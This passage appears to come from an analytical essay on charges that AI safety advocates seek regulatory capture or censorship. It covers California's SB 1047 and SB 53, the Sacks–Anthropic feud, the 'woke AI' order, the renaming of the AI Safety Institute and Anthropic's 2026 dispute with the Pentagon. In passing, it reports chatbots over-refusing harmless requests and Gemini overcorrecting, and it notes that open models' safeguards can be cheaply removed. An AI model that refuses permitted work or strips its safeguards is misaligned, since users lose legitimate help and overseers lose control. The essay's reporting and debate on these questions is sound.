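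Stigler concluded that industries "as a rule" acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Fifty years later, an assessment in ProMarket listed this conclusion first among his overstatements. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises a milder version by the economist Sam Peltzman. A rule can make people safer and still favour large firms. Drug companies, for example, must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large companies can afford the trials more easily than small ones. So a safety law that suits large firms may still be a good law, and those firms may have had no part in creating it.

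Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how such rules attract public support. He had been surprised to find that businesses sometimes feared he would succeed in abolishing costly rules. He compared these rules to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. The two groups don't have to cooperate or even know about each other.

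### Andreessen, Ng and LeCun

In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), applied Yandle's idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He described the Baptists as people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. The bootleggers, in his account, are chief executives who would earn more if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from startups and from open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. He argued that the bootleggers usually win. As an example, he wrote that reformers wanted to break up the biggest banks after the 2008 financial crisis, but the big banks took over the resulting law and grew much larger.

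Andreessen changed Yandle's theory in two ways. In Yandle's example both groups gain, since the Baptists do get the bars closed on Sundays, whereas Andreessen's Baptists are naive and end up wondering what went wrong. He also claimed that many apparent Baptists are really bootleggers, because universities, think tanks or activist groups pay them to spread "AI panic."

This second change stretches the comparison too far. A bootlegger makes more money if the law passes, while a university researcher usually earns the same salary either way. If being paid to argue a position makes someone a bootlegger, the label also fits Andreessen, whose firm had invested in nearly 100 AI developers by 2024 and later helped finance the industry's election spending. His argument about cartels could still be right.

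In October 2023, two prominent AI researchers made a simpler version of the charge, in which the companies spread the fear themselves and don't need sincere campaigners. Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta released its models openly and stood to lose from rules against doing so.

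### Why exemptions matter

Suppose a safety law costs every developer, whatever its size, $5 million a year in testing, audits and legal fees. A firm with $500 million in revenue would pay 1% of its revenue. A firm with $20 million would pay 25%, which might put it out of business. The large firm could reasonably decide that getting rid of a competitor was worth 1% of its revenue.

If the law exempts the small firm, the small firm has the advantage, because it pays nothing while the large firm still pays 1%. The charge of capture therefore depends heavily on which firms a law covers, and the two Californian bills at the centre of the dispute differed on this.

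### SB 1047 and its thresholds

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also applied to developers that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

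Developers of these models would have had to protect them against theft, be able to shut them down, publish a safety plan and report safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2026 they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The purpose was to prevent "critical harm," such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage.

The firm with $20 million in revenue would normally have been exempt. But coverage depended on the cost of training, not revenue, so a startup with rich investors could have been covered before it had many customers. If the firm spent $110 million on computing to train one model, the $5 million would be a quarter of its revenue but less than 5% of its computing bill, and it could probably afford an auditor.

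a16z set out the case that the bill would hurt startups in a letter to Wiener in August 2024. a16z (2024) argued that several young AI companies had already raised more than $100 million, and that the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold each year, so the law would soon cover many more of them. It warned that regulators could change the thresholds from 2027 and that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would have to comply. Large companies had "armies of lawyers" for such work, while startups would have to hire expensive outside counsel.

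Most of these points do not hold for the bill's final text. A startup that raises $100 million has not necessarily spent it on computing for a single model. The bill counted as developers only those whose training or fine-tuning crossed the thresholds, so a startup that cheaply adapted someone else's model had no duties as a developer. Regulators could have changed the number of operations in the thresholds, but the minimum costs of $100 million and $10 million would have changed only with inflation.

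a16z had a better argument about open-source models. Many startups build on models that larger companies release for free. If the risk of a lawsuit led Meta to stop releasing its models, these startups would have to buy access from companies such as OpenAI or Google, and an exemption from audits wouldn't help them. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which defends the bill against most criticisms, accepts that it would make open release harder if a jury found it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions. At the time, someone with the right skills could remove an open model's safeguards in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. But existing law on negligence might have discouraged such releases anyway, so it is hard to say how much difference SB 1047 would have made.

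### The claim that founders could go to jail

Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups, organised a letter against the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports that more than 130 founders signed. According to the letter, AI developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software."

At that point, the bill did require developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, what serious harms their model might cause and whether their precautions might fail. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the claim about jail "categorically false." He wrote that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a developer who made an honest mistake or a wrong prediction would not be guilty of it.

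a16z had described the risk more carefully than Y Combinator. In a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, the danger was that a developer might go to jail for misrepresenting what a model could do. The firm's August letter conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about intent. But it argued that company officers would have to swear to guesses about unlikely disasters, and might fear prosecution for leaving one out. Chris Lengerich, a startup founder, made a related complaint in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. At that stage developers had to say whether a model could have hazardous capabilities before they trained it, which he thought impossible.

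Brookings agreed with Wiener about the law and noted that prosecutors rarely charge anyone with perjury because intent is hard to prove. Some people still worried that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the perjury clause. In August the legislature replaced it with the ordinary civil penalties for lying in documents submitted to the government. The final bill still required a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance.

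The largest fines in the final bill applied only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeated violation. Y Combinator had complained about a real clause but described it falsely, and legislators removed it before the bill reached the governor.

### The two sides and the veto

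Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Google claimed that the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable" places to develop AI. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that a16z launched a campaign website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives.

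Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, lists Ng, LeCun and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li among the bill's opponents. The opponents said it could concentrate power over AI in a few rich companies. The supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Center for AI Safety and Encode, then called Encode Justice. Garry Tan, chief executive of Y Combinator, responded to a list of supporters with ties to effective altruism by writing "EA just doing EA things," which did not address their arguments.

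Some of the opposition had nothing to do with startups. House Science Committee Democrats told Wiener that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored proven ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener replied that other California bills dealt with those harms and that "you can't do everything in one bill." Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill. According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, OpenAI's letter opposing the bill relied more on her position and that of other members of Congress than on its own arguments.

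Anthropic changed its position during the year. In June Amodei said such regulation was premature and that the industry should first agree on its own safety policies. The company then asked for amendments, and the legislature largely removed the state's power to sue over poor safety practices before harm had occurred or become imminent. Brookings judged that this considerably weakened the bill. The amendment helped Anthropic and every other developer the bill covered, including those that still opposed it.

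The state Senate had passed an early version of the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. In late August the Assembly passed the final version by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He began the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them. He also wrote that covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*), because smaller models might prove just as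 dangerous.

Newsom's objection was almost the opposite of the complaint about capture. He faulted the bill for leaving out small models, while Andreessen's firm feared that it would reach small companies. A law that met his objection by covering dangerous models of any size could have imposed the 25% burden in the example. Newsom also asked Li to help lead work on new safeguards. Fortune (2024) noted that her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, so the bill's supporters were not the only people with a financial interest in the outcome.

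The campaign against SB 1047 included false claims and some contempt for the people who supported it. It wasn't scapegoating, though, because opponents were predicting harm from a bill that never became law.

### Sacks's attack on Anthropic

A year later Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which requires AI developers to be more open about safety and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. OpenAI had fought the bill and, after it passed, said the company could "live with it."

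In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of advanced AI. He wrote, "We are growing extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). On 14 October David Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

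Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many issues. He said the company would have preferred a single national standard and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had made no progress on one. He argued that simple rules could benefit the whole industry if they had thresholds to protect startups. He feared that without some openness now, there would later be an overreaction like the one he thought had held back nuclear power.

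Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, extended the attack on Anthropic to safety groups. He said an "AI safety industrial complex" was using its influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in it. Sacks replied that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and Musk endorsed Sacks. Neither Hoffman's praise nor Sacks's reply was relevant to whether SB 53 would keep competitors out of the market. On 21 October Amodei published a statement rejecting "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies. He said he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance that people should make the most of AI's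 helpful uses and limit its harmful ones.

The text of SB 53 would have been a better answer. Its main duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Developers of such models with less revenue have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model and reporting serious safety incidents. In the example, the firm with $20 million in revenue would be exempt from the main duties even if it trained a very large model, and $5 million would be less than 1% of revenue for any firm subject to them. SB 53 therefore protects small companies better than SB 1047 would have.

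Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's role. California lawmakers and advocates had proposed dozens of AI bills in 2024, and Anthropic at first declined to support the most prominent one. SB 53 did not take effect until 2026, so no startup had paid to comply with it by October 2025.

Sacks had a more reasonable worry about the combined effect of many state laws. A startup that sells across the country may have to follow different rules in each state, and it may not be able to afford the same fixed cost twenty times. California's exemption doesn't help if another state's law has none. Anthropic had repeatedly opposed a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws, so it shares responsibility for leaving states free to pass them, as do the legislators who wrote the laws, the governors who signed them and a Congress that had not agreed on a national standard.

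### What would count as evidence of capture

Albergotti thought Anthropic's leaders meant what they said, but a company can profit from a rule it sincerely supports. Better evidence of capture would be that a company lobbied for a particular provision, that the provision costs competitors more than it costs the company, and that fewer new firms enter the market after the law takes effect.

The leading developers' positions provide some evidence about the first two points. The table draws on Axios for SB 1047 and mainly on The Decoder for SB 53.

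| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Public support |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Opposed, then said it could "live with it" |
| Google | Opposed | No public support |
| Meta | Opposed | No public support |
| xAI | Cautious support from its owner, Elon Musk | No public support |

Three of the large developers that would likely have belonged to any cartel created by SB 1047 campaigned against the bill. Their opposition makes Andreessen's account hard to apply here, because the bootleggers in it quietly welcome the law, and most of the companies that would fit that role in California paid lobbyists to stop it. They might still have gained from the bill, since a company may resist a cost to itself even when the cost would hurt its competitors more.

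The case against Anthropic is stronger for SB 53. A law that requires what one company already does costs that company little and may cost its competitors more. Anthropic already published its safety policies and could have gained an advantage over large developers that were less open. But Wiener had pointed out in 2024 that the large laboratories had all publicly promised to test their models for safety, which suggests that the advantage would be small. It would also be an advantage over other large companies, not over the startups Sacks said he was defending.

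Licensing would be much closer to what Stigler described. If developers need permission to train an advanced model, the agency that grants it can keep newcomers out, as the Civil Aeronautics Board kept out new airlines. Neither Californian bill required a licence, but some people concerned about AI safety have called for a licensing requirement, including Jeff Alstott of RAND, whose 2023 plan circulated among congressional staff.

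### Companies and independent advocates

Many critics treat the companies and the independent advocates as one group. After Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026, the partisan newsletter Dossier accused him, Altman and "doomers" in general of building a cartel that would use compliance costs to shut out smaller firms. It also reported that Vance had wondered whether the companies' requests for regulation were a "Trojan horse" to protect them from competition. Vance's question is fair to ask of companies that would help write the rules. Like the marketing charge, it applies much less to independent professors and campaigners.

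It is reasonable to suspect the companies of seeking regulatory capture, but the evidence from California is weak. Anthropic had a commercial interest in both bills and used its influence to weaken the first, but there is no sign that it tried to make either bill harder on small firms. Sacks nonetheless held it mainly responsible for laws that many others had proposed, written and signed. He also blamed it for damage to startups that the reports of his post do not document. His accusation was scapegoating to the extent that it excused Congress, whose failure to pass a national law had left the matter to the states.

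Andreessen's claim that sincere advocates provide cover for companies fits SB 1047 badly, since Encode and the Center for AI Safety were fighting Google, Meta and OpenAI. It fits SB 53 somewhat better because Anthropic and Encode both wanted the bill to pass. Even so, supporting the same law as a company doesn't make an advocate responsible for the company's motives.

Some advocates did have interests of their own. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, was advising Musk's company xAI while he promoted SB 1047. The bill's annual audits would also have created paid work for auditors. Such interests should be disclosed, but they belong to particular people and organisations. Krishnan's term "industrial complex" attributes them to everyone who works on AI safety, including researchers who took no part in either bill.

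## How AI safety came to be linked with censorship and "woke AI"

Some critics on the American right think that people who claim to be preventing an AI catastrophe are really censoring the opinions AI systems may express. The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* argues that Anthropic's founders promised guardrails against runaway AI and instead built "an incredibly sophisticated content moderation system." The newsletter claims that the system stops users from challenging progressive beliefs about climate, gender and elections.

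The Dossier accepts that some people in the field sincerely fear superintelligent AI, but argues that they still "provide intellectual cover for the censorship crowd" because calls to stop AI altogether make strict rules about what AI may say look moderate. It gives no example of a rule that passed because of this contrast. The confusion between preventing a catastrophe and policing speech predates the newsletter, since AI companies and the Biden administration had already called both "safety."

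### One word for three jobs

Researchers began to use the phrase "AI safety" about a decade before ChatGPT made the subject popular, according to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*. They feared that an advanced AI would develop its own goals, deceive people and destroy civilisation. Other specialists were more worried about bias in the software that banks, employers and police forces had started to use.

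ChatGPT's release in 2022 created a third job for AI safety, stopping models from repeating the lies and insults they had learned from nearly the whole internet. Retraining the models would have taken months, so companies in a hurry added guardrails instead, which Axios calls "patchy fixes."

A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent is preventing dangerous misuse. One that gives black and white loan applicants the same advice is avoiding discrimination, and one that declines to write a racist joke is avoiding offensive content. A company can do any one of these well and the others badly, and the people who work on them often have little in common.

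Social media companies already called the staff who removed spam, harassment and hate speech "trust and safety." As these companies built chatbots, they applied the same name, and often the same rules, to the chatbots. Albergotti (2024) reported in the Semafor article *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that Google moved 90% of its Responsible Innovation Team, an AI ethics group, into its trust and safety team.

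The US government did something similar. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra (2024) complains that the order tried to deal at once with doomsday, crime, lost jobs, the power of large technology firms and "algorithmic discrimination." The Commerce Department then set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. According to Albergotti, the institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

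Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that this breadth was not new. She said academic researchers and trust and safety teams had always used "safety" to mean many things, and the British government had tried to narrow it to technical problems with future systems. She also pointed out that protecting young people's mental health and protecting older people from fraud had support in both parties. Her history and the one in Axios can both be true, because two groups used the word for years without paying much attention to each other.

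### Gemini's founding fathers

In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew Black and Asian men when people asked for pictures of America's founding fathers, and it drew ethnically diverse Vikings. Google apologised and said that it had overcorrected for diversity and overlooked "cases that should clearly not show a range," according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025), a National Public Radio report. The correction had a reasonable purpose, since an image generator that draws every doctor as white is also inaccurate. Inserra, who is more critical, writes that Gemini almost always refused to draw white people even when users asked for them, and he cites reports that Google knew the product was overcorrecting.

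The following month a White House advisory committee held a panel on what AI safety should include. One attendee told Albergotti that the term was coming to cover both content moderation, which is inherently political, and uncontroversial work such as keeping AI from helping people make biological weapons. The danger was that "AI safety" would become synonymous with what conservatives call "woke AI."

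Several of the people Albergotti interviewed wanted to separate the subjects again. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted one name for stopping AI from killing everyone and another for making sure banks use it to make fair loans. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, advised people to name their specific worry, such as deepfakes. Albergotti agreed, and compared putting everything under one heading to making the agency that handles workplace accidents also responsible for discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions.

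Yudkowsky also suspected that bias researchers, many of whom scorned the idea of extinction, were broadening the term to stop work on preventing it. He offered no evidence, and Nelson's account suggests a simpler explanation, that they thought the term already belonged to their field.

Even Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, called the confusion of terms "totally absurd". He said there was obviously a difference between preventing existential risk and adjusting the diversity of generated pictures. Google had made the decisions about Gemini's pictures, and people worried about extinction had no part in them.

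### Evidence for the conservative case

Critics of "woke AI" have better evidence than one embarrassing product. In 2024 the researcher David Rozado gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots and other language models tuned for conversation, and most of the results fell left of centre. He also tested models that had been trained only to predict text, not yet in how to behave. They scored close to the centre, though their answers were often too incoherent to prove much. If the difference is real, some of the leftward lean comes from choices that developers make late in training.

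Questionnaires measure a chatbot's political slant only crudely, because its answers may change when someone rewords a question. Experts told National Public Radio that the answers also depend on which part of the internet the chatbot is summarising. They said nobody had proved that a company deliberately built a major chatbot to give liberal answers or censor conservatives. But users who get slanted answers have a fair complaint whether or not anyone intended the slant.

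The critics are also right that the same technique can be used to prevent a catastrophe and to control opinion. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works roughly as follows.

1. Developers train a language model to predict text.
2. People compare pairs of its answers and choose the better one, following the company's written instructions.
3. Developers train a second model to predict those choices.
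4. They adjust the first model until it produces answers that the second model scores highly.

A model learns to refuse when the instructions or the raters' own tastes favour a refusal. It can learn to refuse a request for an essay against voter ID laws in the same way it learns to refuse one for a nerve agent recipe, because the method does not distinguish dangerous facts from unwelcome opinions. Training against real dangers can also make a model refuse harmless requests that sound similar.

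Safety researchers helped invent this technique. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and four colleagues published an early version in 2017 as a way to teach an AI system goals that are hard to write down. They tested it on video games and simulated robots, which did not involve political opinions. Christiano later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. The conservative group MRC Free Speech America counts 57 censorship initiatives under Biden, and its *Initiative #7* names Christiano among the "key individuals" in one of them.

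The group's case against the institute is weak. It says the institute would develop practices "for restricting the information AI algorithms provided," but gives no example of information the institute restricted. It also claims that Biden's order paused research on open-source AI for 270 days so that Google could catch up with rivals. The order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on openly released models, and did not pause any research. The report, published in July 2024, advised against restricting such models for the time being.

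Inserra makes a more careful argument. He asks who decides which values count as "human values" when a company promises to align its AI with them. He thinks the companies copied their answer from social media, where activists, academics and officials had persuaded platforms to treat controversial opinions as harmful. In his view, private companies are free to do this, and unhappy users can switch to another chatbot within minutes. He worries more about government rules that would impose the same limits on every chatbot.

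Yet Inserra also says that firms should prevent their models from producing malware or instructions for biological weapons. His objection therefore applies to much of the work of trust and safety teams but very little of the AI safety community's.

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic tirades. xAI blamed outdated code that instructed Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct." A few sentences from a developer can evidently push a chatbot in either political direction. According to National Public Radio, few of the right-wing commentators who had attacked Gemini said anything about Grok.

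### What happened to misinformation research

Conservatives who accuse AI safety of censorship are often thinking of an earlier dispute over attempts by American officials and academics to limit false claims on social media. Inserra lists several of the government's efforts. The Department of Homeland Security tried to set up a Disinformation Governance Board. A State Department office supported projects that kept some American media organisations from earning money through online advertising. The National Science Foundation paid academics to develop AI tools that platforms could use against misinformation and hate speech. People who know this history have some reason to be wary when officials start to talk about making AI safe.

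The Stanford Internet Observatory suffered more than any other academic group. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, founded it in 2019 to study the abuse of online platforms, including child exploitation and foreign propaganda. Before the 2020 election, it joined the University of Washington and two other research groups in the Election Integrity Partnership. The partnership's analysts looked for false claims about voting procedures and results, and reported some of them to the platforms.

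According to its final report, the partnership flagged 4,832 links. The platforms removed, labelled or otherwise restricted about 35% of them. Critics later said that the partnership had censored 22 million tweets. That number came from the same report, but it was the total number of tweets that the researchers connected with misleading stories in their analysis after the election.

Critics had a stronger complaint about the Virality Project, which tracked claims about COVID-19 vaccines in 2021. In an email to Twitter, the project listed true stories of side effects among material that might make people hesitate to get vaccinated. The observatory replied that it had never asked platforms to remove posts about side effects. Even so, researchers who had set out to study falsehoods were alerting a platform to accurate speech because of its likely effect.

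The political and legal response lasted about three years.

- May 2022: Missouri and Louisiana sue the Biden administration, accusing officials of pressing platforms to suppress lawful speech.
- April 2023: The House Judiciary Committee, under the Republican Jim Jordan, subpoenas Stanford for records of its contacts with platforms and the government.
- May 2023: America First Legal, a group that Trump's adviser Stephen Miller founded, brings a lawsuit that accuses Stanford, Stamos and other researchers of conspiring with the government to censor people.
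- July 2023: A federal judge in Louisiana restricts officials' contacts with platforms and forbids them to work with the observatory for the purpose of suppressing protected speech. An appeals court later strikes out the part about the observatory.
- November 2023: Stamos steps down as director.
- June 2024: Stanford lets the contracts of several staff expire, including that of the research manager, Renée DiResta, and the work on elections ends. The university denies that it is dismantling the observatory and says that research on child safety will continue.
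- April 2025: The National Science Foundation cancels grants for research on misinformation.

The Supreme Court decided the states' case in the same month that Stanford, which had by then spent millions of dollars on lawyers, wound the observatory down. The Court ruled six to three that the states and individual users lacked standing because they could not show an injury that officials had caused and that a court order would prevent. Inserra quotes the Court's finding that officials "played a role in at least some of the platforms' moderation choices." The Court did not decide whether that role was lawful.

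The observatory did some of what its critics alleged, since it reported lawful posts to companies that could remove them. But the platforms made the decisions, and they rejected about two thirds of the partnership's suggestions. Officials had far more power than academics to press a company to change its decisions. The original complaint had substance, but the small research group was still a scapegoat, because it received much more than its share of the blame for what platforms and officials did.

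AI safety researchers are vulnerable to similar treatment. They also exchange information with companies and officials, and a congressional committee can demand their emails even if it doesn't suspect a crime. Their records would look different, though, because an evaluator such as METR tests what a model can do and tells the developer the results, and doesn't ask anyone to take down a citizen's post. Researchers who work on both catastrophic risks and political misinformation would be much easier to attack.

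### From Paris to the "woke AI" order

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 but kept the AI Safety Institute. His replacement order called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas." The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not "AI safety." Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) contains the transcript.

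Vance combined several of the charges against AI safety in one speech. He advised governments to be suspicious when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation. Moments later he accused governments, businesses and nonprofits of using AI to promote "ahistorical social agendas," and recalled image generators that had portrayed George Washington as black. He promised that American AI would never restrict citizens' free speech. Near the end he added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window."

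The US delegation included nobody from the AI Safety Institute. Days later, the British government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer work on bias or AI-generated disinformation, according to Fortune (2025). This further narrowed the British institute's definition of safety, which Nelson had criticised as too narrow a year earlier.

EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a WIRED report, describes how NIST changed its agreement in March with the outside scientists who worked with the American institute. NIST removed "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of its partners. It also removed the task of developing tools to trace where content came from and to label synthetic content, and added a new priority, "reducing ideological bias, to enable human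 flourishing and economic competitiveness."

Stella Biderman, who runs the research nonprofit EleutherAI and worked with the institute, thought the institute had to rewrite its plans "to continue to exist." WIRED could not establish whether anyone in the White House had chosen the new wording, or whether it would change much of researchers' daily work. In *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, Smith (2025) objected that bias in AI is a matter of measurement, not ideology. A bank can check whether its software turns down equally qualified applicants of one race more often, and the result doesn't depend on the politics of whoever runs the check.

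On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that national security had for too long served as a "guise" for censorship and regulation, but he gave no example of censorship. The institute's best-known achievement was a pair of voluntary agreements, which NIST had announced under Biden, to study with Anthropic and OpenAI how to evaluate AI models and reduce their risks.

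Seven weeks later, Trump signed the order on "woke AI," *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Its first example is Gemini's pictures, though it doesn't name Google. It also cites a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people and another that objected to "misgendering" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "an existential threat to reliable AI," using the language of extinction to describe a problem with chatbots' accuracy.

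The order sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. A model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty, and it must be neutral. Under the neutrality condition, developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can easily see them. Companies can meet this condition partly by disclosing the standing instructions they give a model. The order doesn't regulate models sold to other customers, and it doesn't mention loss of control, cyberattacks or weapons.

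Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) criticises the order because developers have to guess what officials will object to when nobody has defined ideological bias. It warns that this burden will fall hardest on small firms, the same objection Sacks had made to safety laws. Brookings also describes how Missouri's attorney general wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after their chatbots ranked Trump last of five recent presidents on antisemitism. He suspected them of disregarding "objective historical facts." His office had also fought the case over Biden officials' pressure on platforms.

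### What stopped and what continued

The administration announced many changes of wording, but not all of them reflected changes in the work. The table lists what happened to the main activities of the institute and its parent agency.

| Activity | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | CAISI kept them as its focus | U.S. Department of Commerce |
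| Voluntary agreements with AI developers | CAISI kept them | U.S. Department of Commerce |
| Checks for backdoors and hidden malicious behaviour | CAISI kept them, with an emphasis on foreign systems | U.S. Department of Commerce |
| Tools to trace content and label synthetic content | NIST removed them from the partners' agreement | EMEA Tribune |
| "AI fairness" and "responsible AI" as expected skills | NIST removed them | EMEA Tribune |
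| Misinformation, DEI and climate change in NIST's guide to AI risks | The White House told NIST to delete the references | Brookings |
| Work on bias in generative AI | NIST gave it to a task group in 2026 | FedScoop |

Groups on opposite sides agreed that the renaming changed little. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute’s core mission under a new name" (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). MRC Free Speech America complained that the administration had rebranded the institute instead of dismantling it.

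In 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of the institute's consortium, a body of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security and one on the bias and limitations of generative tools. The consortium had never published records of its meetings, so outsiders can't tell how much it achieved under the old name.

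Work on catastrophic misuse therefore survived, while work on fairness and misinformation lost official support. The AI ethics researchers whom Yudkowsky accused of taking over the word "safety" lost more from the confusion than his own side did. But his side had losses too. WIRED reported that the administration fired dozens of people at NIST in early 2025, and Lutnick's statement made it part of CAISI's job to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

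On the available evidence, Lutnick's accusation of censorship was scapegoating. The institute had no power over what chatbots said, and nobody has shown that it tried to influence their political slant. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Google, which had built Gemini, a contract worth up to $200 million. Vance was fairer than Lutnick, because he blamed businesses as well as governments and nonprofits.

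### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI won Defense Department contracts at the same time. Anthropic's contract led to a conflict over limits on military use of its models. The company refused to remove safeguards against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to *From oversight to coercion*, a June 2026 Miami Herald essay by the philosopher Michael Gregory.

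On 3 March 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed him to keep its products out of his department's contracts. Trump told the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's model, Claude. Within hours OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon instead. Gregory adds that the military was still using Claude to choose targets in Iran a week after the ban.

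Gregory traces the dispute to the "woke AI" order. He argues that once officials had called basic ethical protections "woke", keeping them hurt companies politically, and the government could present their removal as a correction. The connection is plausible, but the order is weak evidence for it. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, and Anthropic received its contract in the same month that Trump signed the order. The limits in dispute also had nothing to do with diversity or offensive speech. Many civil libertarians on the right would also want to limit domestic surveillance.

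Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results on the same facts.

In August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that the judge saw no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation." The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and Anthropic was not an adversary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judge also found that the government had punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, which the Constitution forbids.

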